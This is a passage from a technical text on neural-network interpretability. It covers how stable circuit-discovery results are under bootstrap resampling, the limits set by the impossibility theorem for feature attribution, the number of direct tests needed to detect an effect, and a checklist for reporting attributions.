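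Whether to test for necessity or sufficiency depends on which error matters. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises stop signs. The network will miss signs without poles if the pole is necessary, and will report signs where there are only poles if the pole is sufficient. For hidden units, switching off the most influential ones tests necessity, and building "experts" from a few units, as Leino and colleagues did, tests sufficiency.

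### How far circuits change under resampling

Finding a circuit adds a step to the estimate, because the researcher must decide which parts of the network to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much this selection depends on the data in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with tasks on indirect objects, verb agreement and choosing a later year.

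In the main test, the researchers made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and found a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

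| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 connections. That is too many for the circuits to be arbitrary, but the remaining connections differ, so not every connection can be treated as an established finding.

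Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise. The table is weak evidence for this. For averages over datasets of equal size, bootstrapping and drawing new data should cause roughly the same variation, so some other difference between the datasets may explain the gap. The researchers also didn't reword the verb-agreement prompts, and circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75 in one of the Llama models. Leaving out that task may have lowered the average error for reworded prompts.

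They traced part of the instability to differences between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of replacing a connection's activation typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from one gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. To estimate an average to within 10% of its value, a researcher needs about 97 prompts when the standard deviation is half the mean, and at least 385 when it equals or exceeds the mean. Even with that many prompts, a tiny change in score can move a connection near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

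The choice of settings can affect the resulting circuit more than sampling does. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing both how EAP-IG combined the scores and what it used to replace activations reduced the overlap between circuits to 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. Because of this difference in size, the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the error rate was no basis for preferring either.

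Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They acknowledge that this overlap measure counts all connections equally, so a stable core could be surrounded by minor connections that keep changing.

Later work tries to reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, whose circuits overlapped at least as much under resampling as those from EAP-IG and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. The paper also finds that different prompt templates activate different circuits, and it analyses each template separately. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on randomly reduced datasets, keeps only the components that appear often enough, and makes no decision about borderline ones. Its circuits for 100 ImageNet classes were highly stable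 across 40 random seeds. However, a method that always returned the same wrong components would also be perfectly stable, so these circuits still need the removal tests.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

More data can't help if the score doesn't contain the answer to the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

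The user wants to know how the output behaves, for instance whether it rises or falls, when one feature changes within a small range around the input. The theorem shows that no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing if the baseline distribution reaches outside this range and the model could be any of a rich set of functions. Neural networks are a rich enough set.

Two functions of one feature show why. Let

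f₁(x) = x/2 and f₂(x) = min(x, 3 − x),

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in each. But at x = 2, f₁ is rising with slope ½ and f₂ is falling with slope −1. The proof generalises this idea by changing the model outside the range of interest until the attribution takes any desired value.

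The theorem is narrower than the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which says it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or distributional influence, because these methods aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can be used to tell reliably whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the range is small enough. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that Integrated Gradients is always uninformative.

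Even without the multiplication, influence can't distinguish the two functions, because its value over the line from 0 to 2 is ½ for both. An average over distant inputs, including a class average, doesn't determine how a function behaves near one input.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies to much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

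Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These tests changed single features or pixels by up to 10% of their range, so they provide little evidence about larger regions of an image.

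Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, n random tests within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests of one feature give a probability of 92%. Testing ten features together requires roughly 20,000 runs for a similar guarantee. Direct tests therefore suit specific questions about a few features, while gradients are more practical for finding candidates among thousands.

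### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attributions of single predictions. It covers the output, features, baseline, approximation, tests and known weaknesses, but describes the inputs only by whether the result is local or aggregated. An influence measure needs a fuller description of the inputs, so the list below adapts their checklist.

1. The model and the exact quantity of interest, including whether it is a raw score or a probability.
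2. The layer, the features or units, and any grouping or rescaling.
3. The distribution of interest, including how the inputs were chosen, their weights, and whether they include the model's errors.
4. The baseline or reference distribution, if there is one.
5. Whether the scores are influences or attributions, and whether they are signed, absolute or otherwise altered for display.
6. The number of inputs and integration steps, the random seeds, the standard errors and any completeness gap.
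7. The standard deviation of the gradients and the share that are positive.
8. The results of at least one removal or small-change test, one stability test and one test with randomised weights or labels.
9. The known weaknesses that apply, such as correlated features or unrealistic inputs along the line.

Most entries can be short. For the population row of the running example, the entries for items 1 to 7 are (1) the class A score x₁·x₂; (2) features x₁ and x₂, without rescaling; (3) four records with equal weight, all classified correctly; (4) no baseline; (5) signed influences of (0, 2); (6) an exact average, with no sampling error; and (7) standard deviations of (1, 1), with positive gradients at two of the four records for x₁ and at all four for x₂.
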